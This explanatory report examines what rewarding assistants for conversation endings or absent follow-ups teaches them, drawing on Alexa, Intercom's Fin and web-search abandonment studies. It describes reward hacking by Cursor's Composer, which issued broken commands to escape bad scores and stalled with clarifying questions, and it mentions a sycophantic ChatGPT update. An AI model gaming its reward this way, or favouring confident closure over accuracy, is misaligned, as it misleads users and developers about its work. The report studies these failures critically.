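# What conversation-ending and no-follow-up signals reward when used to train assistants

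## How does the end of a conversation become a training signal?

Companies that operate AI assistants (chatbots that run on large language models) keep records of how people use them, and some train later versions on those records. The records include what users say about an answer and what they do next, such as writing again, rephrasing the question, asking for a human, saying goodbye or coming back the next day. Some developers count silence, meaning the absence of any further message whatever the cause, in favour of the last answer. Silence is easy to collect but harder to interpret, because a user who believes a wrong answer has no more reason to write again than a user who got a right one.

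Suppose a traveller asks an airline's assistant whether her ticket is refundable. The assistant says she can get a full refund until the day before departure, but the fare is non-refundable. She closes the window without typing anything more and finds out four days later, when she tries to cancel at the airline's counter. The record of the conversation contains one question, one clear reply and no complaint. If the assistant had told her that it could not see her fare conditions, she might well have asked again or asked for a human, and the record would have looked worse even though the answer was more honest.

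### Implicit and explicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives deliberately, such as a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer interprets as a judgement, although nobody asked the user for one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give clicks, copies and skips as examples, and leaving a conversation is another. Researchers classify some signals differently. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to a message, and they call the heart implicit. But a user who holds a finger on a message and picks a heart is judging it deliberately, so the heart is explicit by the definition above.

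Developers want implicit feedback mainly because ratings are so rare. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note that asking users for more ratings interrupts them. When the researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand, they also found plenty of complaints in the later messages but very little approval. If satisfied users seldom say so, it is tempting to count their silence as approval.

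Behaviour, by contrast, costs nothing extra to collect. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, add that it comes from the people the next version will serve, whereas paid annotators may want different things. It is also plentiful. People sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, according to Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*. All of those conversations stop at some point, including the ones without a rating, which are most of them.

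### From log to reward

The developer first logs each message and its time, and often other actions as well. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, uses software on the user's own machine to turn the user's actions into training data. For the traveller, the log would hold her question, the reply and the time she stopped writing. Any record of what happened at the counter would be in another system.

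Next, once the log is complete, the developer uses the user's later behaviour to label each earlier answer with a number, typically 1 for good and 0 for bad. Pang and colleagues did this with 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a social chatbot. One of their rules labelled a message 1 if the user replied to it and 0 if the user quit. A help desk might use the reverse rule, with 1 for a message that ends the conversation, and the wrong answer about the refund would then get a 1. Such a rule also needs a waiting time, because a user who has been silent for ten minutes may still reply.

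Actions other than replying can supply labels too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the company continuously trained its router, the component that picks which model answers a message, on signals that included when users switched models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI later withdrew the router from free and $5 accounts. Developers can also leave silence unlabelled. To measure ChatGPT users' satisfaction, Chatterji and colleagues used an automated classifier that looks for approval or annoyance in the user's next message, if there is one, and sorts exchanges into Good, Bad and Unknown. The traveller sent no next message, so that classifier would have nothing to assess.

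The third step is to train a reward model, which predicts the feedback signal from the text of a conversation. During training, the assistant writes many practice answers that no user sees, so the reward model estimates how a user would have reacted to them. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples. Each contained up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer and a label for whether a heart followed. Hearts were too scarce to learn from at their natural rate, so the researchers raised the share of examples with a heart to 10%. They then took a small language model and replaced its usual output with a single number, the probability of a heart. Training repeatedly compares that probability with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap.

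A reward model trained this way learns whichever features of the text tend to occur with the label, which may include correctness, tone, topic or a tidy last sentence. If the label is user silence, the model will give high scores to answers that resemble those people didn't reply to. It can't check, for example, whether an airline ticket is refundable unless the developer adds the airline's fare rules to its input.

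The last step is to train the assistant itself with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, describes the procedure. The developer gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, rates them with the reward signals, and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Pang and colleagues avoided the computation needed for retraining by leaving the chatbot unchanged. They had it write 20 candidate replies and sent the user the one with the highest score.

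Developers usually combine a behavioural signal with other rewards. Han and colleagues fixed the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, with a separate reward model for each, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the predicted probability that a user would react with a heart. A large company would probably do the same with a reward for the user not following up, so the effect of that reward would depend on how heavily the others penalise false answers.

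The speed of the loop also matters. Jackson and colleagues say that Cursor can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. At that pace, an airline could release 19 versions in the four days before the traveller reached the counter, and the label 1 on her conversation could have influenced most of them.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward through behaviour that does not serve the reward's purpose. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not it serves that purpose.

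Composer, Cursor's coding model, learned to avoid bad scores in two ways. Coding assistants issue commands to other software, for example to open a file, and Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained a malformed command. Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the quality of the model's edits, and Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it had not written could not be penalized. Jackson and colleagues report that the rate of editing would have fallen sharply if they had not noticed this and changed the reward.

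Both cases are relevant to silence because they depend on a missing observation. In the first, the developers treated a missing result as no result. A developer who rewards silence goes further and treats a missing complaint as a success. An assistant could then raise its score by giving better answers, or by giving answers that leave the user with nothing to ask.

Jackson and colleagues reasonably counter that real users are trying to get something done and are harder to fool than a simulated test, so each hack soon shows up as a kind of bug report. That seems right for code, where a bad edit often breaks something within the hour. It is much less convincing for the refund, where the user finds out about the problem days later and somewhere else.

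### What a missing reaction can mean

Wang and colleagues put the difficulty into one line. Let *Y\** be 1 if the user truly likes the answer, *T* be 1 if she is disposed to act on her opinion, and *Y* be 1 if the developer observes the action, for instance copying the text. Then

*Y* = *Y\** × *T*.

Copying an answer shows that the user liked it. If she doesn't copy it, there are three possibilities: she disliked it and would have copied a better one, she liked it but doesn't tend to copy answers, or she disliked it and wouldn't have copied any answer.

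Suppose that 700 of 1,000 answers please their users, and that only pleased users ever copy an answer. If the questions are factual and 80% of pleased users copy the answer, 440 answers go uncopied, of which 140 (32%) were liked. If the conversations are casual and only 2% of pleased users copy anything, 986 answers go uncopied, of which 686 (70%) were liked. An uncopied answer was therefore probably disliked in the factual setting but probably liked in the casual one. Wang and colleagues propose a way to estimate this split between liked and disliked answers from the data.

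Reading silence as approval has the same problem in reverse. Users complain only if they are unhappy and bother to write, so the silent group includes both contented and unhappy people. The traveller, however, was content, so even a perfect estimate of *Y\**, the user's preference, would still have been 1 on the day of her conversation. Correcting for quiet users recovers their satisfaction at that moment but doesn't show whether the answer was true.

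Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024) write in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* that people may leave a system that generates answers because they got what they wanted or because they have lost hope of getting it. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) assume that users may never state their judgment in the conversation, and they train simulated users to produce a private rating at every turn. The alternative explanations below include giving up, which Aliannejadi and colleagues name, and others that are merely plausible. How common each is will vary by product.

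| Signal | Usual reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | The answer met the need | The user gave up; someone interrupted her; she went to check elsewhere; she believed a false answer |
| No rephrase | The assistant understood the request | The user dropped the request and changed the subject; she asked again in a new conversation or a search engine |
| Explicit goodbye | The user left content | Politeness after a useless exchange; a reply to the assistant's own farewell; belief in a false answer |
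| Session timeout | The user had finished | A phone call or a lost connection; a search for a booking number; a check on another site |
| No request for a human | The assistant solved the problem | The user could not find the option; she expected a long wait; she telephoned instead; she believed a false answer |
| No return | The product disappointed | The need arose only once; the user changed jobs or devices; a rival was cheaper |
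| Return | The product is useful | The earlier answer failed and the user needs a repair; habit; an employer requires the tool |

The rival causes sometimes distort the signal only a little, though how much they do so has to be measured. *Bsmooth* (2016) studied how a search system can learn which meaning of an ambiguous term a user intends. It compared the meanings people chose when asked outright with those implied by their acceptance of a default. It found a gap of about 5%, which it attributed to laziness, and concluded that implicit feedback should work nearly as well as explicit feedback. This result may not extend to cases like the traveller's. People can usually tell at a glance whether a system has understood a word as they meant it, but she had no such easy way to check whether her fare was refundable.

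### One ending, opposite labels

Whether an ending counts for or against the assistant depends on what the product is for. In a social chatbot or companion app, the conversation is the product, so a developer may well count an ending as a failure. Pang and colleagues followed this reasoning when they gave the label 0 to messages after which the user quit. Training for continued replies also has side effects. A voice assistant is meant to carry out commands, and *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) lists stopping the assistant, talking over it and leaving before the task is complete as signs of dissatisfaction. Customer-service companies, by contrast, often count a case as solved when the customer leaves without asking for more help, a practice known as assumed resolution.

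The end of a conversation is harder to interpret with general-purpose assistants, because people use the same product for refund advice and for company. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares whether users leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. These statements describe how OpenAI judges the product and don't establish that it trains on the absence of a follow-up. They do show the practical difficulty of counting an ending as a success, since someone must first know what the user came for and whether she got it.

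### What would count as evidence

The central question is whether rewarding an assistant when users end the conversation or don't follow up favours confident closure over accuracy. Confident closure means making the user feel the matter is settled, whether or not the answer is right. The two often coincide, since a correct and complete answer also settles the matter. They conflict when the assistant is wrong but sounds sure, or when the honest answer is that it does not know.

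The most direct evidence would come from training two copies of an assistant in the same way, except that one is also rewarded when the user sends no follow-up, and then asking both copies questions with known answers. The developers would need to compare how often each copy answers correctly, confidently states a falsehood, and admits it doesn't know. Few experiments have trained an assistant on the absence of a follow-up alone and then checked its accuracy.

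Logs can provide weaker evidence, if someone has checked the answers against an outside source. If users stop replying as often after confident errors as after correct answers, a reward for silence cannot separate the two. If they stop *more* often after confident errors than after answers that honestly express doubt, the reward favors the errors. This would be less of a concern if most errors brought users back to complain before the developer assigned the label. Studies of web search, voice assistants and customer service offer evidence about how people behave after a poor answer. Inferring what a model would learn from that behavior takes a further step, which can fail if, for instance, a strong separate reward for factual accuracy outweighs the reward for silence.

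## Where has the absence of a complaint been counted as success?

One of the clearest examples of counting the absence of a complaint as success comes from Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that learned from users' behaviour to repair misunderstood requests, and defines success as "the absence of failure". Intercom, a customer-service software company, bills its clients by a similar rule, and a research system from 2026 applies a milder one to the user's next message.

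### Rewriting requests at Alexa

If a user asks for the band Imagine Dragons and Alexa transcribes the request as "play maj and dragons", it apologises that it can't find the artist. Some users then give up, some ask for pop music instead, and some repeat the name more carefully. Ponnusamy and colleagues wanted to use the careful repetitions to correct the same error for all users. The next time Alexa transcribed a request as "play maj and dragons", it would replace it with "play imagine dragons" before interpreting it. It wouldn't ask the user to confirm the change, because the researchers considered confirmation questions annoying in themselves.

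The researchers took three months of anonymised Alexa logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, each a series of requests from one customer to one device with no more than 45 seconds between consecutive requests. Alexa's language software had already turned each request into a structured interpretation, such as "play music, album name: despicable me", so the researchers could count different wordings of the same request together.

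The researchers then added an ending, either success or failure, to every session. A session ended in failure if the user's last words were an interruption such as "stop", or if Alexa's last response admitted a problem, such as not finding the artist, and the user said nothing more. Apart from a few edge cases that the paper leaves out, every other session ended in success. When the user says nothing more, Alexa therefore scores worse for admitting that it can't find something than for giving a wrong result, which is a problem if the aim is accuracy.

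Together the sessions form an absorbing Markov chain. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and an absorbing state is one that the process never leaves. Here each interpretation of a request is an ordinary state, and success and failure are absorbing states. The probabilities come from the logs. If request B follows request A half of the time, the probability of moving from A to B is 0.5.

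To judge whether B would be a good replacement for A, the system computes

score(B) = *P*(success | B) × [*P*₁(B | A) + *P*₂(B | A) + *P*₃(B | A) + …].

*P*(success | B) is the proportion of times that B led straight to success. *P*ₙ(B | A) is the probability that a user who starts at A is at B exactly *n* requests later, so the sum includes people who reach B only after other attempts. B becomes a candidate if its score is higher than *P*(success | A), the same proportion for A. The system picks the candidate with the highest score. In practice, it considered at most five requests ahead, since about 97% of the paths were no longer than that.

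Suppose that 20% of sessions with request A end silently after it, 30% fail, and in the other 50% the user rephrases A as B, which succeeds 90% of the time. B scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and A scores 0.20, so Alexa would rewrite A as B. That is sensible, because half of the users have shown that they meant B.

Now suppose that Alexa responds to A with a plausible but wrong result. This time 80% of users say nothing, and the other 20% notice the mistake and rephrase the request as B, which again succeeds 90% of the time. B scores 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and A scores 0.80, so Alexa doesn't rewrite A as B. Collecting more sessions won't correct the error while those proportions hold. If everyone who isn't silent moves to B, Alexa rewrites A only when fewer than about 47% of users are silent, which means more than half of all users have to notice the mistake.

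Nearly all the paper's examples concern music or radio, where this danger is smaller because a user hears within seconds that the wrong song is playing and can say "stop".

#### What the results cover

Ponnusamy and colleagues annotated 5,679 pairs of original requests and rewrites and judged 93.4% of the rewrites accurate. In a production A/B test lasting more than two weeks, rewriting reduced the defect rate by more than 30%. Three months after release, distinct rewrites that did significantly better than the unchanged request outnumbered those that did significantly worse by 11.8 to 1.

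These figures are good evidence about the repairs the system attempted but much weaker evidence about the errors it missed, because the annotated sample consisted of rewrites the system had proposed. A request that the system classed as successful because users stayed quiet would not have been in the sample.

The system also made bad rewrites, such as turning "play carter five by lil wayne" into "play carter four by lil wayne", and "play swaggy playlist" into "shuffle my songs". Ponnusamy and colleagues explain that when a request keeps failing, users may change their minds and ask for something similar, or try several things and end with a generic command. The system treated the substitute they settled for as what they had originally wanted.

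Amazon had safeguards against this. A separate model, the friction detector, used the user's request and Alexa's response to estimate whether an exchange had gone badly. Before each daily update, the system compared friction with and without each rewrite and blacklisted rewrites that led to significantly more. That could remove the Lil Wayne rewrite, but it couldn't add a missing one, so it would not help with the request that 80% of users accept in silence. The team also sent a weekly sample of traffic to annotators, who might have noticed such an error, though the paper doesn't describe any way for their findings to override the score.

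#### The 2022 successor

Two years later, Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, reported that rewriting requests had distorted the data the system learned from. If Alexa learns to replace "play theme" with "play team by lorde", users stop complaining. But the log omits the replacement, so "play theme" looks like a successful request. The system then drops the rewrite, the complaints return, and the cycle repeats. Treating every rewrite as if the user had said it causes the opposite error. When Alexa wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", the system attributes the failure to the original request.

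The new version distinguishes users' requests from Alexa's rewrites and weights each rewrite by the evidence that it helped. A neural model scores the quality of interactions, and the system estimates the probability that sessions with the rewrite go better than sessions without it. The system gives a rewrite less weight if the user's next request resembles the rewrite in spelling or sound, since that suggests the user still wants the same thing. In almost six weeks of A/B testing, the new version reduced defects relative to the old one in all six languages, by between 22.73% (German) and 31.22% (French).

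This made the system depend less on silence and more on the quality model, whose errors it inherits, as Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that if a popular rewrite suddenly stops working, the system may need about as much negative feedback as the positive feedback already recorded before it reacts. Many customers could have a bad experience in the meantime. The researchers suggest giving recent sessions more weight, and they relied on other filters that update more often. If few users notice an error, though, the system might never get enough negative feedback to react.

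### Billing for resolutions at Intercom

Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers customers' questions for other companies, and charges those companies by result. *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, an Intercom help page by Sher, defines a confirmed resolution as one where the customer responds to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks", and an assumed resolution as one where the customer "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". Either costs the company $0.99. Fin's pricing page for companies that use another firm's helpdesk adds a 24-hour wait after Fin's last reply.

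The two pages also cover less tidy endings:

| What happens | How Intercom counts it | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| The customer writes "Ok thanks" after an answer | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves after an answer, contented or frustrated | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| The customer asks for a person but goes quiet when Fin asks for more information | Resolution | $0.99 |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't respond | Abandoned | None |
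| Fin gives no answer and the customer leaves | Abandoned | None |
| Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person | Escalation | None |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Resolution withdrawn | $0.99 deducted |

The third row involves more than silence, because the customer has explicitly asked for help. It applies when the client has turned on a setting that collects information first.

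If the airline in the earlier example used Fin, the false answer about the refund would count as an assumed resolution and cost the airline $0.99. If Fin instead said it had no answer and the traveller left, the airline would pay nothing. The charge would stand even after she discovered the error at the counter four days later, because Intercom deducts it only if she returns to the same conversation.

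So Intercom earns more from an answer than from an admission of ignorance, at least in the short run. But an airline that keeps dealing with false promises may cancel its contract. Intercom also charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure the client designed to end with a human, so handing a customer to a person sometimes earns Intercom as much as answering.

Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* argues that resolution is a better measure than deflection (the proportion of conversations that never reach a human) because it counts problems the agent solved. This is persuasive for confirmed resolutions. An assumed resolution is much closer to a deflection, since the main evidence for both is that the customer didn't ask for anyone else. The distinction could affect a large share of conversations. Outlearn, another vendor, writes that silence after the AI's answer is the most common outcome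 in its own data, although it has a commercial interest in making its competitors' counting look generous.

#### Customers' objections

bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a client writing on Intercom's forum, checked four weeks of tickets. Fin had been involved in 40 and had marked 16 as resolved, but the client judged that 9 of the 16 weren't solved at all. That would reduce the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5% (the post says 12.5%, which appears to be a slip). The client wanted Intercom to stop assuming a resolution whenever a member of staff had to write to the customer after Fin.

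Intercom had announced such a rule for billing at an event a few days earlier. In the forum thread, it withdrew the announcement as a mistake, said that the charge depends on whether the customer asks for further help, and added that it was considering changes to how it measures resolutions. The client suspected that Intercom was worried about abuse, which is plausible because a client could avoid every charge by having staff send a short message after each answer. The drawback is that Intercom ignores a fairly good sign that the first answer failed.

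Another client reported far fewer problems. evidueMaker (2026) started the forum thread *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* while exploring a product to audit Fin. One participant described a few audits at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month. Typically, only a handful were counted as resolved while the customer was still struggling. In most of those, Fin had given a good answer that the customer had not followed or had not liked. Both reports rest on the client's own judgement, and the first covers only 16 resolutions, but the gap between them is too wide to put down to chance. The reliability of an assumed resolution therefore probably depends a lot on the client's customers and on how it has set up Fin.

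The thread opened with a question about how often customers come back by email, phone or a new chat, where Intercom wouldn't connect the second contact with the first. Nobody supplied a figure. Another participant pointed out that the problem gets worse when Fin can take actions. A customer who reads that a refund is on its way will leave happy whether or not the payment system has processed it.

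Intercom has kept its definition of a resolution, but in mid-2026 it changed the denominator of the resolution rate. The new denominator leaves out conversations in which Fin never had a chance to answer, according to Sher in *Update to Fin performance metrics*. In the help page's example, 250 resolutions are 33% of 750 conversations under the old method and 50% of 500 under the new one. A higher rate after the change may therefore reflect the new calculation.

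### Training Fin's models

Intercom's price list doesn't establish what Fin's models learn from, because a company can bill by one measure and train on another. In February 2026 Intercom's chief AI officer, Fergal Reid, said on the podcast Chain of Thought that his team had built a "resolution model" to judge whether an answer had sufficiently resolved the customer's query, as a substitute for the signal from real users. The team used its output in reinforcement learning, along with rewards for suitable length and sensible use of bullet points, and verdicts from language models acting as judges.

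This is the reward-model step described earlier, with resolution as the label. But at that point Fin's main answers still came from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and Intercom was training smaller models for supporting tasks such as summarising the customer's question. Reid's account shows that Intercom had used predicted resolution as a reward, but not how the company trained its own answering model.

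Intercom released that model, Apex 1.0, the following month. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* credits the result to the company's own evaluations and billions of data points from customer service. VentureBeat described Intercom's reinforcement learning as "grounded in real resolution outcomes" and reported that it taught the model to tell when an issue was resolved and when a customer was still frustrated. The company's Fin AI Group lists GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, among its techniques. Intercom has not disclosed the reward or what part, if any, assumed resolutions played in it.

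The published results are also hard to connect to accuracy. VentureBeat reported resolution rates of 73.1% for Apex 1.0, 71.1% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and 69.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Intercom wrote that one large gaming client's rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight. Neither report separates confirmed from assumed resolutions, and Intercom's usual rate includes both. Apex's two-point lead over GPT-5.4 amounts to 20 extra resolutions per 1,000 conversations. All 20 customers could have received better answers, or some could have believed a wrong answer or given up.

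Another reason for caution is that slower responses increase Fin's resolution rate, according to the notes to Reid's interview. Perhaps slower systems do more work on each answer. But the rate includes assumed resolutions, so it would also rise if customers got tired of waiting and didn't ask a second question.

Intercom reports separately on hallucinations, or statements that a model makes up. Apex 1.0 produced 65% fewer of them than Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to VentureBeat. The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) gives the same percentage but compares Apex with Sonnet 4.0. Sonnet 4.0 is a natural baseline because Apex replaced it in Fin, but the discrepancy between the two reports is unresolved.

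Intercom reports Apex 2.0's results in confirmed resolutions, the stricter kind. On Fin's product page, it says the model produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. It also says that Apex for Procedures, a model for multi-step tasks, produces 15% more confirmed resolutions and 37% fewer hallucinations than Claude Sonnet 5. Intercom advertises on the same page that Apex asks for clarification instead of guessing, even though the company earns nothing if the customer ignores the question.

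These figures count against the idea that optimising for resolution must make a support agent less truthful. A confirmed resolution requires the customer to write something, so people who leave in silence don't add to the count, and hallucinations fell at the same time. But Apex 2.0 has a stronger base model as well as new training data, so the improvement may have little to do with the reward. The percentages are also relative, so a 16.5% reduction could mean a fall from 2 hallucinations per 100 answers to 1.67, or from 10 to 8.35. A customer may also thank Fin for a wrong answer, as the traveller could easily have done.

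### Scoring the next message by keywords

The milder rule requires the user to write something. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that stores each user's working preferences as short notes, such as a preference for seeing every step when solving algebra, and retrieves a few for each new request. The system learns which notes to retrieve for which user, but the language model that writes the answers doesn't change.

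Hao and colleagues take their training signal from the user's next message. They reason that if the user carries on without correcting the response or restating a preference, the exchange probably went well. Their simple formula checks the message for words such as "incorrect" and "redo", which contribute −1, and words such as "thanks" and "continue", which contribute up to +1. If the message is on a very different subject, the system shrinks the score, because a change of subject is weak evidence about the quality of the previous answer.

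Taken literally, then, a message that contains none of these words scores 0. It can still work as praise, because the system compares each score with the user's running average. The size of the update is

*g* × (*r* − *b*),

where *r* is the score of the message, *b* is the average for that user, and *g* is a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the outcome the system attributes to the retrieved notes. Take a user who often complains and has an average of −0.3. With *g* at its default of 0.5, a neutral message gives 0.5 × (0 + 0.3) = +0.15, and the system becomes more likely to retrieve the same notes again. For a user who often says thanks and has an average of +0.3, the same neutral message gives −0.15. The absence of a complaint counts as success only for people who usually complain.

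A user who leaves sends no next message, so the last answer gets no score. This avoids rewarding silence, but it also means the formula does not penalize a response that drove the user away. Hao and colleagues observed that their simulated users sometimes ended a session early because the first responses were weak.

Unlike Intercom's figures, these results directly measure correctness, because the tasks were math and programming problems with known solutions or tests. The researchers ran 3,600 sessions per method, with a language model playing the users. Their system solved 55.2% of the tasks, and a rival method that writes itself a summary after each session solved 54.4%, which was not a statistically significant difference. But users had to write about 7% less with the researchers' system, and fewer of its sessions ran out of turns (26.4% against 28.8%). The reward made the collaboration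 smoother but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

That is mildly reassuring, but the design left little room for harm. The reward could only influence which preferences the assistant looked up, so it couldn't teach the model to sound more certain or to stop admitting doubt. Rerunning the learning step with half of the negative keywords removed changed nothing, but adding unreliable ones more than doubled the size of what the system had learned about each user and largely changed its direction. Hao and colleagues accept that a word list may miss subtler feedback. They have built a replacement that uses a language model as the judge, but they haven't yet tested how it affects what the system learns.

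## What does search research say about users who leave without clicking or asking again?

Search engineers at first assumed the opposite of what Intercom assumes. If someone clicked nothing and typed nothing more, they concluded that the results had failed. Each result on a search page has a link and a few lines of text called a snippet, and engineers long took a click on a result as approval. They call leaving a results page without a click abandonment, and some worked specifically on reducing it.

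The assumption became less safe as results pages began to answer questions themselves. Someone who types "weather New York, NY" and reads the forecast at the top of the page has no reason to click. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Li, Huffman and Tokuda of Google called this "good abandonment", meaning that the results page itself meets the user's need.

### How much abandonment is good?

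Li and colleagues took 3,600 abandoned queries from one week of Google's logs in autumn 2008, from phones and PCs in the United States, China and Japan. They counted a query as abandoned only if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours, the same period Intercom uses on other firms' helpdesks.

The researchers couldn't tell from the logs what users had wanted, so they judged the queries by hand in two steps. They first asked whether an ideal results page could have met the need, which gives an upper limit on good abandonment. They then checked whether Google's actual page had met it. The query "taxi fare nyc from la guardia" passed only the first test, because a results page could easily state the fare but Google's didn't.

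The upper limits, as shares of all abandoned queries, were:

| Country | Phone | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

Google's results pages clearly or possibly met the need in about 70% of these potential cases on phones and 56% on PCs. *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) gives the resulting US estimates as 36% of abandoned phone queries and 14.3% of abandoned PC queries. Li and colleagues concluded that treating all abandonment as a bad sign is a mistake. Their figures give even less support to treating it all as a good sign, since most abandoned queries in 2008 didn't look like successes.

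The estimates rest on guesses about what people wanted, and the researchers describe a case where their guess would have been wrong. One of them was watching a basketball game and searched on his phone for "iupui", the name of one of the teams. They would have classified this as a search for the university's website, which only a click can satisfy. But he wanted to know what the letters stood for, and he put his phone away after reading the name on the results page.

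Abandonment logs also leave out searches people have stopped trying. Requests for local addresses and phone numbers were the largest class of potential good abandonment on Chinese PCs, but less than 3% on Chinese phones. Google's pages handled many of these requests badly, and Li and colleagues suggest that phone users may have given up on them after earlier failures, which would mean the sample missed the worst-served users.

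Search companies have since deliberately made clicks less necessary. *Why Don't You Click* (2021) describes how commercial search engines extract better snippets and build richer results to minimize users' effort. It uses the term "zero-click" for searches that the results page satisfies entirely. If this works, clicks fall, so a company needs another way to tell whether its users are satisfied.

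### Testing the rule that silence means satisfaction

The simplest alternative is to count an abandoned query as a success unless the user rephrases it. Williams and colleagues tested this rule, which they call optimistic, on phone searches. It is very close to rewarding an assistant whenever the user doesn't follow up.

The researchers gave 60 people five quick tasks, such as converting a measurement or finding the score of a recent game, and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after each. Ratings of 4 and 5 counted as satisfied. If a person was satisfied with a task, the researchers labelled her last query satisfied and all her earlier ones unsatisfied. If she wasn't, they labelled every query for that task unsatisfied. Of the 461 abandoned queries, 148 (32%) were labelled satisfied.

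The optimistic rule identified 93% of the satisfied queries, but only 45% of the queries it labeled satisfied actually were. Its overall accuracy was 61%, while labeling every abandoned query a failure would have been 68% accurate.

The 45% slightly understates how often silence meant satisfaction. The rule passed about 170 unsatisfied queries, but only 80 tasks in the study left the person unsatisfied, so at least half of those queries were not the person's last. The person must have searched again in words that the rule didn't recognise as a rephrase. Among last queries alone, at least 65% were satisfied (148 out of at most 228), which still leaves up to 35% unsatisfied. The researchers had also told participants to stop once they had found the answer, which probably made silence a better sign of satisfaction than it is in ordinary use.

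Williams and colleagues repeated the test on real queries logged by a digital assistant in June 2015. Paid judges saw each query with a screenshot of the results and the queries before and after it, and decided whether the user had been satisfied. They judged the user satisfied in 45% of the 3,489 abandoned queries analysed, and in 49% of those the optimistic rule passed. Knowing that the user hadn't rephrased therefore raised the chance of satisfaction by about four percentage points. The judges' labels were uncertain, since the first two judges agreed only 73% of the time.

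A developer can learn a fair amount from a user who rephrases a query, and much more than from one who doesn't ask again. When the optimistic rule classed a query as a failure, it was right 93% of the time in the user study and 71% of the time in the logs. The way the researchers labelled earlier queries inflates the first figure but not the second.

Users sometimes abandon a search for reasons unrelated to the results. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) surveyed people about past searches and also asked people for their reasons at the moment they abandoned a search. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments was unrelated to satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

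#### Scrolling, reading time and cursor movement

Williams and colleagues then tried to separate good from bad abandonment by what people did on the page. They inferred how often a user swiped and how long each answer was on screen from the part of the page visible at each moment. Total time on the page did not correlate significantly with satisfaction. Users who spent longer on an answer tended to be slightly more satisfied, and those who swiped more or spent longer on ordinary results tended to be slightly less satisfied, presumably because they were still looking. Most of these correlations were weak, at 0.2 or below.

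A model that combined these gestures with information about the queries was right 75% of the time in the user study and 68% in the logs. Of the queries it classified as satisfied, 59% in the study and 63% in the logs were. That is clearly better than the optimistic rule, but if a developer rewarded the queries the model classified as satisfied, more than a third of the rewards would still go to queries that didn't satisfy the user.

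Researchers have also used mouse movements to tell good abandonment from bad. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (2021) did this with neural networks trained on the cursor's path, without hand-designed features. The paper recommends that search engines that need to be sure about good abandonment tune the model for precision, which means accepting fewer cases but being right about a larger share of them.

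Williams and colleagues excluded from their main models any feature that the search engine directly controls, such as whether the page contains a weather box. This matters for training because, if users who see a weather box tend to be satisfied, a ranking system trained to raise predicted satisfaction could learn to put weather boxes at the top of every results page. Adding such features raised accuracy to 78% in the user study and 70% in the logs, but the researchers preferred a less accurate measure that was harder to game.

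A reward model that predicts silence from the text of a conversation has no such protection. In training, the user's message stays fixed and only the assistant's answer changes, so predicted silence can increase only through changes to the answer.

### What the end of a session adds

Microsoft researchers studied how searches end before Li and colleagues named good abandonment. For *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, they built a browser that recorded people's activity in a workplace and asked them to judge both the pages they visited and their whole search sessions. Behaviour was associated with stated satisfaction, and the best models for individual pages combined clicks, time spent on the results page, and how the user left a page or ended the session. The manner of leaving was therefore informative alongside other behaviour, but the models predicted users' own ratings,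 which don't show whether they had the right answer.

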